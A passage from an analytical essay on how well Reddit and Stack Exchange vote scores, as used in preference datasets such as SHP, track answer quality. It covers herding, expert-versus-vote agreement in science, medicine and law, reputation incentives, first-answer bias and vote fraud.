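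According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. An extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but other readers corrected it with upvotes that more than offset them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning the final rating depends partly on which votes came first.

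Muchnik and colleagues found this upvote effect for stories on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or entertainment. If the same is true on Reddit, votes on SHP's political arguments are more prone to herding than votes on its engineering questions.

On Reddit, the asymmetry was reversed for comments. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program that cast random votes on new posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014. The program recorded each item's score four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups.

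| Where the extra vote went | Average effect of an upvote | Average effect of a downvote |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | no lasting loss |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | no clear change | −37% |

A downvoted Reddit comment was also 46.6% less likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000. Other statistical tests detected some effect of upvotes on comments, but did not clearly show that upvotes raised the average score.

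The two sites probably differ because they order comments differently. Glenski and Weninger point out that the news site put the newest comments first, so an extra vote couldn't change a comment's position. Readers there must have responded to the rating itself. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default displays only the top 200, so a single early downvote can hide a comment in a busy thread. The comment then gets fewer votes because fewer people read it, even if nobody copies the downvote.

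The 37% figure is less reliable than it looks. The program gave every comment an equal chance of an upvote, a downvote or no vote, yet the paper reports 35,704 upvoted comments and only 28,952 untouched ones, a gap far too large to be chance. The paper also puts the total at 128,316 comments in one place and 96,486 in another. If comments dropped out of some groups more often than others, the groups may no longer be comparable. The groups of posts don't have this problem.

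Herding can make a disagreement look larger than it is. When readers split 80–20 in the invented example, the dissenting comment gets twice as many downvotes as upvotes, so its first vote is a downvote two times out of three. The majority's comment starts with an upvote about 89% of the time. If later readers follow those first votes, or never see the dissenting comment because of them, the gap between the comments' scores grows even if no one else disagrees.

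SHP's timing rule doesn't correct for this, because a later comment can also get a lucky first vote. Stanford warns that models trained on SHP may not predict what people would prefer if they voted without seeing a score.

### What changes when people can't downvote?

Some political subreddits have hidden the downvote button, partly because people used it against content they disliked rather than content that didn't belong. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, studied how discussion changed afterwards. They trained a language model to recognize features such as factual arguments and emotional language, and applied it to 155 million comments posted in 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. They then compared the nine subreddits that had changed their voting buttons with similar ones that hadn't.

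Discussion became more reasoned after moderators hid downvotes, and less reasoned if they then removed upvotes. In r/politics, 47% of comments contained a factual or structured argument when readers could upvote and downvote. The share was 49% with only upvotes and 40% with no votes. These raw percentages aren't adjusted for changes over time, and the researchers don't claim that the voting options caused the differences.

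The study measured what people wrote, not which comments voters favored, so it can't show whether people vote for comments they agree with. Still, arguments got worse when votes disappeared, which would be odd if voters rewarded only agreement. One possible explanation is that upvotes reward good reasoning to some extent, while downvotes do more to discourage unpopular views.

A field experiment by Matias and colleagues, which Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite, supports the second part of that explanation. Hiding downvotes in political subreddits increased the share of commenters who had not commented there before. The experiment doesn't show whether these newcomers held minority views.

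*Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), which examines arguments about guns on Reddit, suggests showing how a comment's votes divide between a community's active members and other people. This would help researchers as well as readers, because a comment that regulars downvoted and visitors upvoted is more likely to have gone against the community's particular tastes than one that both groups downvoted.

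### Disagreeing with the asker in r/changemyview

About 11% of SHP's pairs come from r/changemyview, where posters invite disagreement, so both comments in a typical pair dispute the poster's view. A model can't learn from these votes to flatter the poster by agreeing, because few of the comments agree.

Votes could favor the majority's view even if they don't reward agreement with the poster. Suppose someone posts that the minimum wage should be $15. One reply argues that it should be $25, and another that there should be no minimum wage. Both disagree with the poster, but left-leaning users will probably prefer the first and right-leaning users the second. A model trained on these votes could learn to contradict the poster while still favoring the majority's view.

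When two replies criticize a post from the same position, voters' opinions of that position have less effect on which reply scores higher. Voters who reject the position would lower both scores, so the preference label would depend more on which argument is better. Researchers could isolate these pairs by annotating the position each reply takes and comparing only replies that take the same one.

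Voters in r/changemyview can't behave exactly like those in the 80–20 example. If they did, a post stating the majority's view would score +70, but replies arguing against it would score −20 and fall below SHP's minimum score. A post stating the minority's view would score −20, so SHP would exclude the whole thread. Questions that split voters this unevenly would yield no pairs of opposing replies, however good the arguments were.

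SHP nevertheless has tens of thousands of pairs from this community. The community's questions may divide readers more evenly, many readers may have no firm view, or voters may reward good arguments for conclusions they reject. The last explanation would be the most reassuring for a dataset about helpfulness, but we can't tell from the scores which is right.

Efstratiou followed all of the roughly 77,000 users who appeared in r/changemyview during 2018 and found that disapproval didn't seem to drive them out in the short term, though its longer-term effect was less clear. Dissenters may therefore stay long enough to keep posting arguments, even if SHP excludes those that score badly.

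The community also recognizes successful arguments with "deltas", which *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) describes as a separate system from votes. A poster whose view has changed can reply with a delta and explain what changed it, according to *Winning Arguments* (2016). In *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), only about 1% of comments on social and political posts earned a delta (38,165 of about 3.7 million). Among comments that the poster answered, about 7% did.

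A delta records the poster's own judgment, and an unpopular argument can earn one. It doesn't always mean that the poster abandoned their view. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes those cases from ones where the poster modified the view or only conceded a good point. A delta also doesn't prove that the argument was correct, since a poster can be talked into a mistake.

Comparing deltas with scores would show how often the reply that persuaded the asker also had the highest score. Researchers would have to count only votes cast before the delta, because publicly announcing that a comment changed someone's mind could attract more upvotes.

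## Do highly voted answers match expert judgment in medicine, law and science?

An argument can persuade the asker and most other readers and still be wrong. In medicine, law and science, experts can often spot the mistake, so researchers can test votes against expert judgment. They show an expert two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and count how often the expert picks the one with the higher score:

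agreement = pairs where the expert picked the higher-scored answer / all pairs judged

Guessing gives 50%. Even perfect votes wouldn't reach 100%, because experts disagree with each other.

Most studies of Reddit advice measure only its accuracy, which doesn't show whether voters favor the better answers. Suppose doctors check the top comment in 100 threads and find that 70 are correct. Voters chose well if only 50 of the second-ranked comments are correct, but if 90 are, readers would do better to read those instead. A reward model learns from the difference between two answers, so researchers need expert ratings of both.

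Some researchers have assumed that votes identify the best advice. *TuringAdvice* (2020), a test of how well language models give advice, compared the models' advice with top-scoring Reddit comments, on the grounds that voters consider these the most helpful. Goyal and colleagues more cautiously treat a score as a sign of a community's approval, not of accuracy. Stanford warns that SHP's preferred answers are not necessarily more factual, and notes that most comments cite nothing to support their claims.

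### Science and general explanation

The most direct test comes from *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023). The researchers hired 13 experts through the freelance marketplace Upwork, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. For 65 questions, the experts compared a highly upvoted Reddit answer with one that had fewer upvotes and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The questions were posted in the second half of 2021 on r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, both of which are in SHP.

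| Field | Experts | Pairs | Experts chose the higher-voted answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Technology and computer science | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| Average of the fields | | 65 | 62.4% |

Votes therefore did only a little better than guessing. With only 65 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be from barely above chance to almost three in four. The results for single fields are much less certain. For example, random guessing would match the law expert on at least six of ten pairs 38% of the time.

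Disagreement among the experts explains only a little of the shortfall. Across the whole study, which also included machine-written answers, two experts judging the same pair agreed about 80% of the time. Suppose that experts in a field share a best judgment, and that each departs from it independently and equally often. Each expert would then follow the shared judgment about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. Votes that followed it perfectly would agree with a single expert 89% of the time. To agree only 62.4% of the time, they must follow it in about 66% of pairs:

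0.66 × 0.89 + 0.34 × 0.11 ≈ 0.62

Xu and colleagues were mainly studying machine-written answers and included these pairs as a sanity check. They call upvotes a "noisy proxy" for quality. They describe no control for posting time, so some higher-voted answers may have won because they were posted earlier. SHP's timing rule might raise the agreement somewhat, but SHP also includes pairs that differ by a single vote, which should lower it.

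Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts 68% of the time, compared with 62.4% for votes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first also includes pairs with a machine-written answer, but length seems to have matched expert judgment about as well as votes did.

In another 75 pairs, the team also had experts compare a highly upvoted answer with one from GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. The experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time on average, and 90% of the time in law and economics. They clearly favored the human answers only in history, where those answers were also by far the longest. A high score shows at most that voters preferred an answer to the others in its thread, all of which may be mediocre.

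### Medicine

No published study appears to have compared vote scores with clinicians' ratings of competing answers on r/AskDocs or any other health subreddit. Several similar studies collected ratings for only one answer per question, or for whole threads.

In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 300 posts with photos from r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions. For each post, three dermatologists made their own diagnoses and rated the highest-voted comment that offered one. In 31% of the posts, that comment named a condition that none of the three had suggested. The comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.33 out of 5 for being misleading or dangerous.

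These results are hard to interpret even as a measure of accuracy. All three dermatologists agreed on only 52.3% of the posts, perhaps because of poor photos and short medical histories, so a comment that differed from all three wasn't necessarily wrong. The dermatologists could also see the comment while making their diagnoses, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. More importantly, they didn't rate any lower-voted comments, so we can't tell whether voters had picked the best diagnosis in the thread.

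Studies that compare doctors with chatbots have the same gap. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, four medical practitioners rated replies to 50 questions posted on r/AskDocs in 2025, comparing answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged "Physician". This design can show whether a chatbot's answer is better than the top physician reply, but not whether that reply is better than physician replies with fewer votes.

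In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) had eight doctors and nine people without medical qualifications rate 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox, including nine from Reddit. The raters placed the thread in the better half of the scale in 63 of 78 complete assessments. This is reassuring about the advice as a whole, but they judged entire threads rather than individual comments.

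The best large comparison of lay and medical preferences uses chatbot answers. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions, mostly labeled by general users' preferences, and had three physicians judge each pair again. Individual physicians agreed with the original label 60% to 64% of the time, close to what Xu and colleagues found for Reddit votes.

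Much of that mismatch may be ordinary disagreement, because the physicians often disagreed with each other too. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. In a split, only one of the three pairings of physicians agrees, so two physicians agreed on average about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448/3). A physician was therefore only 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to agree with a colleague than with a user. By the same calculation as before, the users' labels followed the physicians' shared judgment in about 66% to 72% of pairs.

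Unlike Reddit voters, whoever made these labels compared both answers directly. A Reddit score combines many people's opinions, which should cancel out some individual mistakes, but timing and herding also affect it. The result shows how far lay and medical taste can differ when people compare answers side by side, but it doesn't measure the gap between Reddit scores and medical opinion.

Clinicians' preferences also reflect more than medical correctness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) used ratings of answers to explain clinicians' choices in 5,146 comparisons. Accuracy and harmlessness accounted for 48.3% of what the ratings could explain, and length, clarity and completeness for 51.7%. In urology, the share for accuracy and harmlessness was 33.6%. The study calls the other three traits "surface" features, but that label doesn't fit completeness, because an answer that omits a warning sign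 can be dangerous.

Formatting is more clearly a surface feature. *MedArena* (2026) collected preferences from 305 clinicians, who tended to favor answers with bold text and slightly disfavored lists. Length had no clear effect. If doctors respond to bold text, their agreement with votes could partly reflect a shared taste in presentation.

### Law

r/legaladvice supplies more than three times as many of SHP's pairs as r/AskDocs, but no published study appears to have checked the scores there against lawyers' ratings. The ten law pairs that Xu and colleagues tested are a poor substitute. One expert judged all of them, and the questions came from r/explainlikeimfive, where people usually want to understand how the law works. On r/legaladvice, they want to know what to do about a landlord or a court date, and a good answer depends on the jurisdiction and the facts.

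Legal scholars have mostly asked whether people should use such forums at all. In *Crowdsourcing Justice*, Dylag (2024) studied legal conversations on Reddit and concluded that crowdsourced advice may be appropriate in certain contexts, given that most people can't afford a lawyer. A LexBlog commentary said this endorsement mainly helps readers who can tell good legal information from bad, because Reddit usually gives no way to identify commenters or assess their sources. Above the Law made a similar complaint about r/legaladvice, where readers can't tell which answers come from lawyers unless the writers identify themselves.

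Researchers at the University of Washington showed lawyers cases based on r/legaladvice posts and asked them when an AI system should give legal advice. They did not ask the lawyers which comments were right.

A lawyer might not be the best judge of legal answers. The Stanford law professor Deborah Rhode told Vice that experience with a particular kind of problem matters more than a legal credential, citing studies in which specialists without a law degree outperformed lawyers. According to the article, the specialized knowledge of r/legaladvice's moderators is one of the forum's strengths. SHP excludes comments by moderators, so it may leave out some of the forum's best-informed answers. Researchers who test the forum's votes should probably recruit housing specialists for housing questions and employment specialists for employment questions, rather than one general practitioner for everything.

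### Why would voters and experts disagree?

The simplest reason is that most voters can't check the answer. One of Xu and colleagues' biology experts rejected an answer about blood clots because it said blood thinners break clots down, which they don't. Someone without medical knowledge would find that claim natural, since the name suggests it.

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 by crowdworkers, ordinary people OpenAI had paid to judge answers in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers', while conciseness and specific details swayed crowdworkers more often than experts. This isn't surprising, because a reader can see that an answer is short but needs to know the subject to see what it leaves out.

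The experts and the crowdworkers judged different questions. The crowdworkers were also not Reddit voters, and they had source documents to consult, which Reddit voters often lack. But both groups most often gave ease of understanding as the deciding reason. Votes for a clear explanation may therefore reflect something experts value too, especially when the reader is a beginner.

Cole and colleagues' ratings show that laypeople aren't always easier to please than experts. Each thread received a total from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). For a Reddit thread asking whether something was chickenpox, four doctors gave an average of 18, while three parents gave 12.3. For another thread, about whether to vaccinate children against chickenpox, the doctors gave an average of 9.8 and the parents 12.7. These groups are tiny, but the contrast is plausible, because parents may have had no way to tell that a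 diagnosis was poor, whereas many have opinions about vaccines.

Confidence can also mislead readers who can't check a claim. A doctor who writes "it could be several things, and nobody can tell without an examination" may be giving the best possible answer, but a commenter who knows nothing could write the same sentence, and a confident diagnosis sounds more knowledgeable. When only an examination could settle the question, the physicians who helped Lyu and colleagues write criteria for medical answers wanted an explicit statement of limits and no definitive diagnosis. The win-rate change for unqualified answers in SHP can help to show whether voters penalize this kind of caution.

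A correct answer can also be dull. The dermatologists in Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues' study recommended seeing a dermatologist in 88.6% of their assessments, though they acknowledged that dermatologists have an interest in that advice. If they were right, "see a dermatologist" is the most useful comment under almost every photo. It may be important news to the asker, but regular readers have seen it many times and have little reason to upvote it again. The study can't show how voters treat such comments, because it considered only comments that included a diagnosis and would have skipped this one even if it had the highest score.

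Something similar may happen with legal advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants rated themselves more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The researchers had asked the lawyers, who were unpaid, to keep their advice succinct, so people may have preferred the model's advice because it was fuller. The ratings don't show which advice was legally better.

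Experts also have their own tastes. One of Xu and colleagues' experts preferred one explanation of the filibuster partly because the other "lacks formal writing" and contained the words "to shut him up". Voters on a forum called "Explain like I'm five" might reasonably prefer the informal version.

### What brings votes closer to expert judgment?

A minority of knowledgeable voters can be enough to put the correct answer first. Suppose that a thread has one correct answer and one wrong one, and that each voter backs one of them. A fraction c of the voters can check the claims and always choose correctly. Of the rest, a fraction u prefer the correct answer for other reasons. Its share of the votes is then

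c + (1 − c)·u

If the wrong answer is more appealing and only 40% of the voters who can't check the answers choose the correct one, it still wins as long as more than a sixth of all voters can check. If 30% of them choose it, the threshold rises to about 29% of all voters. A community can therefore improve its votes by attracting more people who can check the answers or by helping everyone else guess better.

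Verified flair lets readers who can't judge the medicine in an answer vote for the doctor who wrote it. Flair is a label that Reddit shows next to a username, and on r/AskDocs a "Physician" label means that the user has sent the moderators proof of their credentials. *MedScore* (2025) used flair rather than votes to build a set of 300 medical answers. It selected only commenters with one of 113 professional labels and ignored scores, on the grounds that they would favor popular answers over informative ones.

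But flair certifies a person's credentials, not the accuracy of their answer. If a physician is wrong, the label makes the mistake more persuasive. A commenter's reputation in r/askscience may likewise attract votes regardless of the answer's quality. No study seems to have measured whether scores match clinicians' judgments more often when answers carry flair. SHP doesn't record flair, so a reward model trained on it may instead learn to favor a professional tone, which anyone can imitate.

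Required citations give readers who aren't experts something to check. r/AskHistorians expects citations, and history had the highest agreement between votes and experts in Xu and colleagues' study. But the study had only five history pairs, so the result could easily be luck, and the community's strict moderation may also explain it.

Corrections can inform readers who would otherwise have guessed whether an answer was right. Cole and colleagues point out that people on a forum can counter a wrong answer or fill in what is missing. If a pharmacist replies to a popular comment to warn that the dosage it gives is dangerous, later voters can take the warning into account. But the votes cast before the correction remain, and SHP leaves out the pharmacist's reply because it includes only top-level comments.

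It is harder to recruit enough voters who can check the answers themselves. r/AskDocs had more than 550,000 subscribers by January 2024, according to *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset*. A sixth of them would be over 90,000 people, and the forum seems unlikely to have that many with medical training. Subscribers with medical training may vote more often than others, but Reddit doesn't publish votes by profession.

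People who can check an answer may also gather in forums where few others vote. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied how Reddit users respond to legal advice written by AI. In specialized legal forums, 65.9% of reactions discussed the substance of the law, but posts received an average of 2.5 reactions. When so few people respond, one careless vote can reverse the order of two answers, even if most voters know the law.

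## What kind of answer does Stack Exchange reputation reward?

On Stack Exchange, upvotes add to the author's reputation, and enough reputation can give them many of a moderator's powers. People who want reputation have a reason to write whatever earns upvotes, so the reputation rules shape the answers in a dataset as well as the votes on them.

### What is a vote worth?

The values below come from Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the workplace version of the site. The public network's help page *Vote up* gives the same values for upvotes, and its FAQ *How does reputation work* gives the same values for downvotes.

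| Event | Change in reputation |
|---|---:|
| Someone upvotes the author's question or answer | +10 |
| The asker accepts the author's answer | +15 |
| Someone downvotes the author's question or answer | −2 |
| A user downvotes someone else's answer | −1 for the voter |

A user can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and suggested edits, the value of 20 upvotes. Accepted answers don't count towards this limit, and neither do bounties, the extra points a user can offer for an answer. An upvote on a question used to earn only 5 points.

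An upvote adds 10 points to the author's reputation and a downvote subtracts 2, so an answer can earn more reputation than another with a higher score. An answer with 30 upvotes and 20 downvotes scores 10 and earns its author 260 points, if the votes arrive slowly enough to stay under the daily limit. An answer with 15 upvotes and no downvotes scores 15 and earns 150 points.

The point values therefore give writers little reason to avoid contested questions. The page order gives them more reason, because a contested answer can rank below one that nobody objected to and then earn fewer points.

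The one-point penalty may make some people hesitate to downvote, but it is small. In May and colleagues' sample, the average man had lost at most 22 points by downvoting, and he had 1,703.

### How can someone earn points quickly?

An upvote adds the same reputation whether the question is easy or hard, and whether the vote comes in the first hour or ten years later. The obvious strategy for gaining reputation is to answer many questions on widely read topics, and to post before anyone else.

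None of the rules mentions speed. *What factors affects the speed of receiving accepted answers on Q&A websites?*, a study of four Stack Exchange sites, describes the incentives as focusing on the quantity and quality of answers rather than their speed. Speed still helps indirectly, because the first answer is the only one on the page until a second appears.

*Building Reputation in StackOverflow* (Bosu, Corley and colleagues, 2013) examined how the ten fastest contributors to reach 20,000 points did so. These contributors took between 64 and 95 days and averaged nearly 12 answers a day. Their median answering times ranged from 3 to 22 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for all contributors. Each of them hit the daily reputation limit at least 40 times.

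The researchers advise newcomers to consider topics with many questions but few experts, such as Excel or Facebook. But only one of the ten contributors had any such topic among his ten main ones, and most worked in crowded fields such as Java, C# and SQL.

Crowded fields have more rivals but may also have more voters. Bosu and colleagues found that 27% of questions about Adobe's tools had answers but no upvotes for any of them, compared with 11% of questions about handling text strings. An expert whose answer gets no upvotes earns no reputation for it unless the asker accepts it.

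The researchers picked these ten people because they had succeeded. Others may have answered just as fast in the same fields and earned much less reputation.

Luck also matters a lot. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points. The typical user earned nothing from 35% of their answers and got 12% of their reputation from a single answer. About 14% of these users earned most of their points by asking questions.

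One answer in the study had 27,928 upvotes, about as many as 2,500 average answers by Jon Skeet, the first person to reach a million points. Skeet had written 34,077 answers, which averaged about 11 upvotes each. Nobody can know in advance which answer will become famous, so a writer who wants points does well to post many answers.

Some experts may not care about reputation. Researchers at TU Delft distinguished Stack Overflow's highly active users ("sparrows") from its experts ("owls") and found that owls are less driven by incentives. Reputation may therefore influence the many routine answers more than the best answers to hard questions.

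### How much does it help to be first?

Four of the ten fastest earners wrote the first answer to a question more than 60% of the time. They also had the four highest shares of top-voted answers, averaging 62%, compared with 48% for the other six. (Bosu and colleagues say the four also had the highest acceptance rates, but their own table puts one of the other six in second place.)

First answers may simply be better, because experts answer quickly. Bosu and colleagues found that contributors with a silver or gold badge in some topic took a median of 12 minutes to answer, half the median for contributors overall. *Discovering Value From Community Activity On Focused Question Answering Sites* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2012) also reports that reputation was related to speed, and that an answer's chance of being chosen as best depended strongly on when the answers arrived.

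In *How big is the fastest gun in the west bias* (2014), Jon Ericson, who worked for Stack Exchange, tried to measure the advantage of answering first. The site's users call this problem "the fastest gun in the West". He took questions with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score, and subtracted the later answer's score from the earlier one's.

When the answers came one to five minutes apart, the first scored 0.43 points higher on average, which is worth about 4 points of reputation. This advantage was largest when the answers were about two minutes apart and had nearly disappeared at half an hour. Answers posted two minutes apart probably differ less in quality than answers posted a day apart, so this comparison is fairer than most. Ericson still warned that it may overstate the bias, since good programmers may also read and type quickly.

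He concluded that a better answer can usually overcome a half-vote disadvantage. That seems right for most questions, but when only one vote separates the answers in a preference pair, a two-minute delay could decide the label.

Acceptance adds to the reward for speed. Bosu and colleagues put the chance that an asker accepts the first answer at 44%, so acceptance earns the first answer an average of 6.6 points. Later answers can also be accepted, so the advantage of being first is smaller than that.

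An answer can be both quick and complete, because its author can edit it. A writer can post two correct sentences within a minute and add the explanation, the example and the exceptions later. The early votes stay with the answer when its text changes, so a researcher who combines the final text with the total score credits some votes to sentences the voters never saw.

### What do voters respond to?

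The best evidence on how voters choose between answers comes from Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*. They used about five million posts and 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and 2014. For each vote, they recorded the state of the available answers just beforehand. They fitted a statistical model to find which features made an answer more likely to get the vote.

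The two features that mattered most were the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers to that question. Both had more influence when the question had more answers. A voter can easily read two answers, but with fifteen, many people probably read the top one and whatever else stands out.

Burghardt and colleagues considered whether later answers might be improvements on earlier ones. If so, voters should favor newer answers more strongly as answers accumulate. But posting order mattered little, and it mattered less as the number of answers grew. The researchers couldn't rule out that people who vote late, when there are many answers, are less careful voters.

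They also could not fully separate these shortcuts from quality. An answer is usually at the top because earlier voters liked it, and a long answer may contain more of what readers need. So someone who votes for an answer that is both the longest and at the top of the page might have read all the answers before choosing it.

Voters favored answers that contained a large share of all the words written in answer to a question. A 200-word answer has two-thirds of the words if its only rival has 100, but a tenth if its rivals have 1,800 between them. The effect of word count itself was slightly negative, which Burghardt and colleagues took as a hint that people prefer somewhat shorter answers.

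That is a weak basis for saying that Stack Exchange rewards brevity. When the model holds an answer's share constant, the answer can be shorter only if its rivals are shorter too. The negative effect may therefore reflect differences between threads more than differences between answers in the same thread. A writer who wants votes does better to write more than the competition.

Other features had little effect, including the number of links, readability and the author's reputation. On r/askscience, by contrast, information about the author helped predict which comment would win. The score displayed on an answer also seemed to have little direct effect. If that is right, early votes on Stack Exchange attract later ones mainly by moving an answer up the page.

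Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although its text was the same. Burghardt and colleagues attribute this to the acceptance mark. But in those years Stack Exchange also moved accepted answers to the top of the page, and the researchers mention only scores when they describe the page order. Some of the increase may come from the better position.

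Askers relied on an answer's position and length even more than voters did. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that askers are less able to recognize a correct answer, and that a high score may be a better sign of quality than acceptance. This makes the accepted mark a less reliable check on whether votes reward helpfulness, since the asker may have picked the first long answer that looked right.

### Does a recognizable style result?

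People often describe a typical Stack Overflow answer as one that opens with the solution, shows it in a block of code, explains it briefly and stops. The incentives make this style plausible. A writer in a hurry has no time for a preamble, and a code block takes up space on the page and gives readers something they can try at once. (Whether the code is correct is a separate question.)

Burghardt and colleagues' model had no features for code blocks, greetings, directness or hedging, so it can't show whether voters reward them. The results for the features it did include only partly support the usual description of the answers voters reward. Links and readability had little effect, and length relative to other answers mattered more than conciseness.

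Voters may not be responsible for the plain tone either. Stack Exchange lets users edit each other's posts, and they can cut "Hi there" or "Hope this helps!" from an answer long after people have voted on it. If editors remove pleasantries from good and bad answers alike, few remain in the final texts, and we can't learn whether voters disliked them by comparing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones.

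The effect of hedging on votes is harder to predict. A programmer who can run the code has no reason to write "this might work", and a voter can run it too. But when the fault depends on the asker's computer, which nobody else can see, "it may be a driver problem" is the honest answer. It would be useful to know how voters treat hedged answers to each kind of question, because a penalty for hedging would be reasonable when others can run the code but harmful when they can't see the computer.

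### Do other sites on the network reward the same things?

Position and word share mattered on non-technical sites too. Burghardt and colleagues fitted their model separately to technical sites, non-technical sites and the forums where members discuss site policy, and found similar behavior in all three. The shortcuts seem to come from how people use a page of ranked answers, whatever the subject.

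Their strength should still vary between sites because it depends on how many answers a question gets. Questions averaged eight answers on Programming Puzzles & Code Golf, where people compete to solve small programming tasks, and one on the site for Magento, an online-shop program. Votes on Magento's answers are therefore less exposed to the problem, even though both sites are technical.

Ericson found a first-answer advantage on every site he checked. It was largest, at 4.1 votes, on Skeptics, where people ask for evidence about doubtful claims. Voters there may not care more about speed, because the gap also depends on how many votes answers usually get. If answers on one site get ten times as many votes as on another, the same relative advantage produces a gap ten times as large. Small sites also have few answers posted within minutes of each other, so a handful of popular questions could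 dominate the average.

Voters on different sites may use similar shortcuts and still prefer different kinds of writing. On Interpersonal Skills, where people ask how to handle a relative or a colleague, readers can't test an answer by running it, so they have to judge whether the advice sounds wise. A story about a similar quarrel may persuade them. Reddit's advice and science communities seem to differ in how they value personal experience. If Stack Exchange's sites do too, a model trained on the whole network would learn from conflicting examples of how personal an answer should be.

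The asker's choice of accepted answer probably also influences scores more on Interpersonal Skills than on Stack Overflow. Voters favor whatever is at the top, and Interpersonal Skills kept the accepted answer there while Stack Overflow didn't.

### How do people cheat?

Points that bring status and power also attract fraud. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the forums where members discuss how the sites work, and identified six kinds of fraud in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021). The most commonly reported kind is the voting ring, in which friends repeatedly upvote each other. In one reported case, students from a single university opened dozens of accounts, posted poor questions, answered them with mostly plagiarized text and upvoted the results.

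Rings may be less dominant than this suggests, because the researchers found the posts by searching for "voting ring". Other users manipulated bounties. An asker could award one to a friend who had copied someone else's answer, or offer one to draw attention to a weak question. The asker recovers a 50-point bounty once the question gets five more upvotes, now worth 10 points each. It took ten upvotes when each was worth 5 points.

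In revenge voting, a user downvotes a series of posts by someone who has annoyed them, perhaps by criticizing one of their own posts. Unlike a voting ring, this damages preference data by lowering the scores of answers that may be good.

A small voting ring can affect a preference pair. If five friends upvote each other's answers, each answer gets four upvotes. For the typical user in Wang and colleagues' study, 62% of answers earned no more than 10 points, the value of a single upvote. Four votes from friends would lift a bad answer above most of these.

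Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also wrote two programs to find suspected cheats. One looked for small groups who answered each other's questions so quickly that others had little chance to join in, and the other looked for sudden jumps in reputation. Stack Overflow had taken points away from about 60–80% of the users the programs flagged. That figure measures how well the programs worked, and the study doesn't establish how many users cheat.

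When Stack Overflow cancels fraudulent votes, those votes should also disappear from data researchers collect later. But Stack Overflow often penalized only one or two members of a suspicious group. The others may have been innocent, or they may have cast fraudulent votes that are still in the data.

### How do these incentives differ from Reddit's?

Reddit users also collect points, but points on Stack Exchange bring more privileges, which until 2025 included the right to vote. According to a student project at Stanford (2010), the displayed reputation and vigorous moderation by users had kept Stack Overflow formal and on-topic. The students also believed that its users wouldn't downvote an answer just because they disagreed with it. That seems optimistic, since the voter loses only one point per downvote, though programming questions give people less to disagree about than political ones.

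The two sites also differ in which questions they welcome. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit's voters favor posts that invite broad discussion, whereas Stack Exchange removes posts that are overly subjective or likely to start a discussion. A question about one error message leaves less room for jokes and personal stories than "What's the worst advice you've ever received?"

The narrowness is meant to serve later readers. Stack Overflow (2011) explained that for every person who asks a question and gets an answer, hundreds or thousands will read the exchange later, perhaps for decades. It therefore encouraged people to keep editing old questions and answers after the asker had left. Anderson and colleagues likewise describe a shift from helping one person towards creating knowledge with lasting value for a broad audience.

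By that standard, the incentives worked well for many years. In Bosu and colleagues' data, which ran to August 2012, the median first answer arrived within 15 minutes, only 9% of questions had no answer, and askers had accepted an answer to 62%. Competition for points gave people a reason to answer questions without pay, and their answers built up into an enormous archive that programmers could search.

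It also means that most of an old answer's votes may come from people who had a similar problem, not from the asker. These voters have reason to prefer an answer that applies to many cases and leaves out the asker's circumstances. Someone who finds the answer through a search a year later doesn't need reassurance or three questions about the asker's computer, though the asker may have needed both.

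## What does a reward model learn from these votes?

A reward model trained on votes can learn any feature of the text that winning answers tend to share, whether that feature reflects helpfulness or only the audience's taste.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such features in seven preference datasets, including the Reddit pairs in SHP-2. Li and colleagues chose their 19 attributes before examining any votes, but Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could also find traits nobody had thought to look for.

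### How did the researchers find the features?

Their method has three steps:

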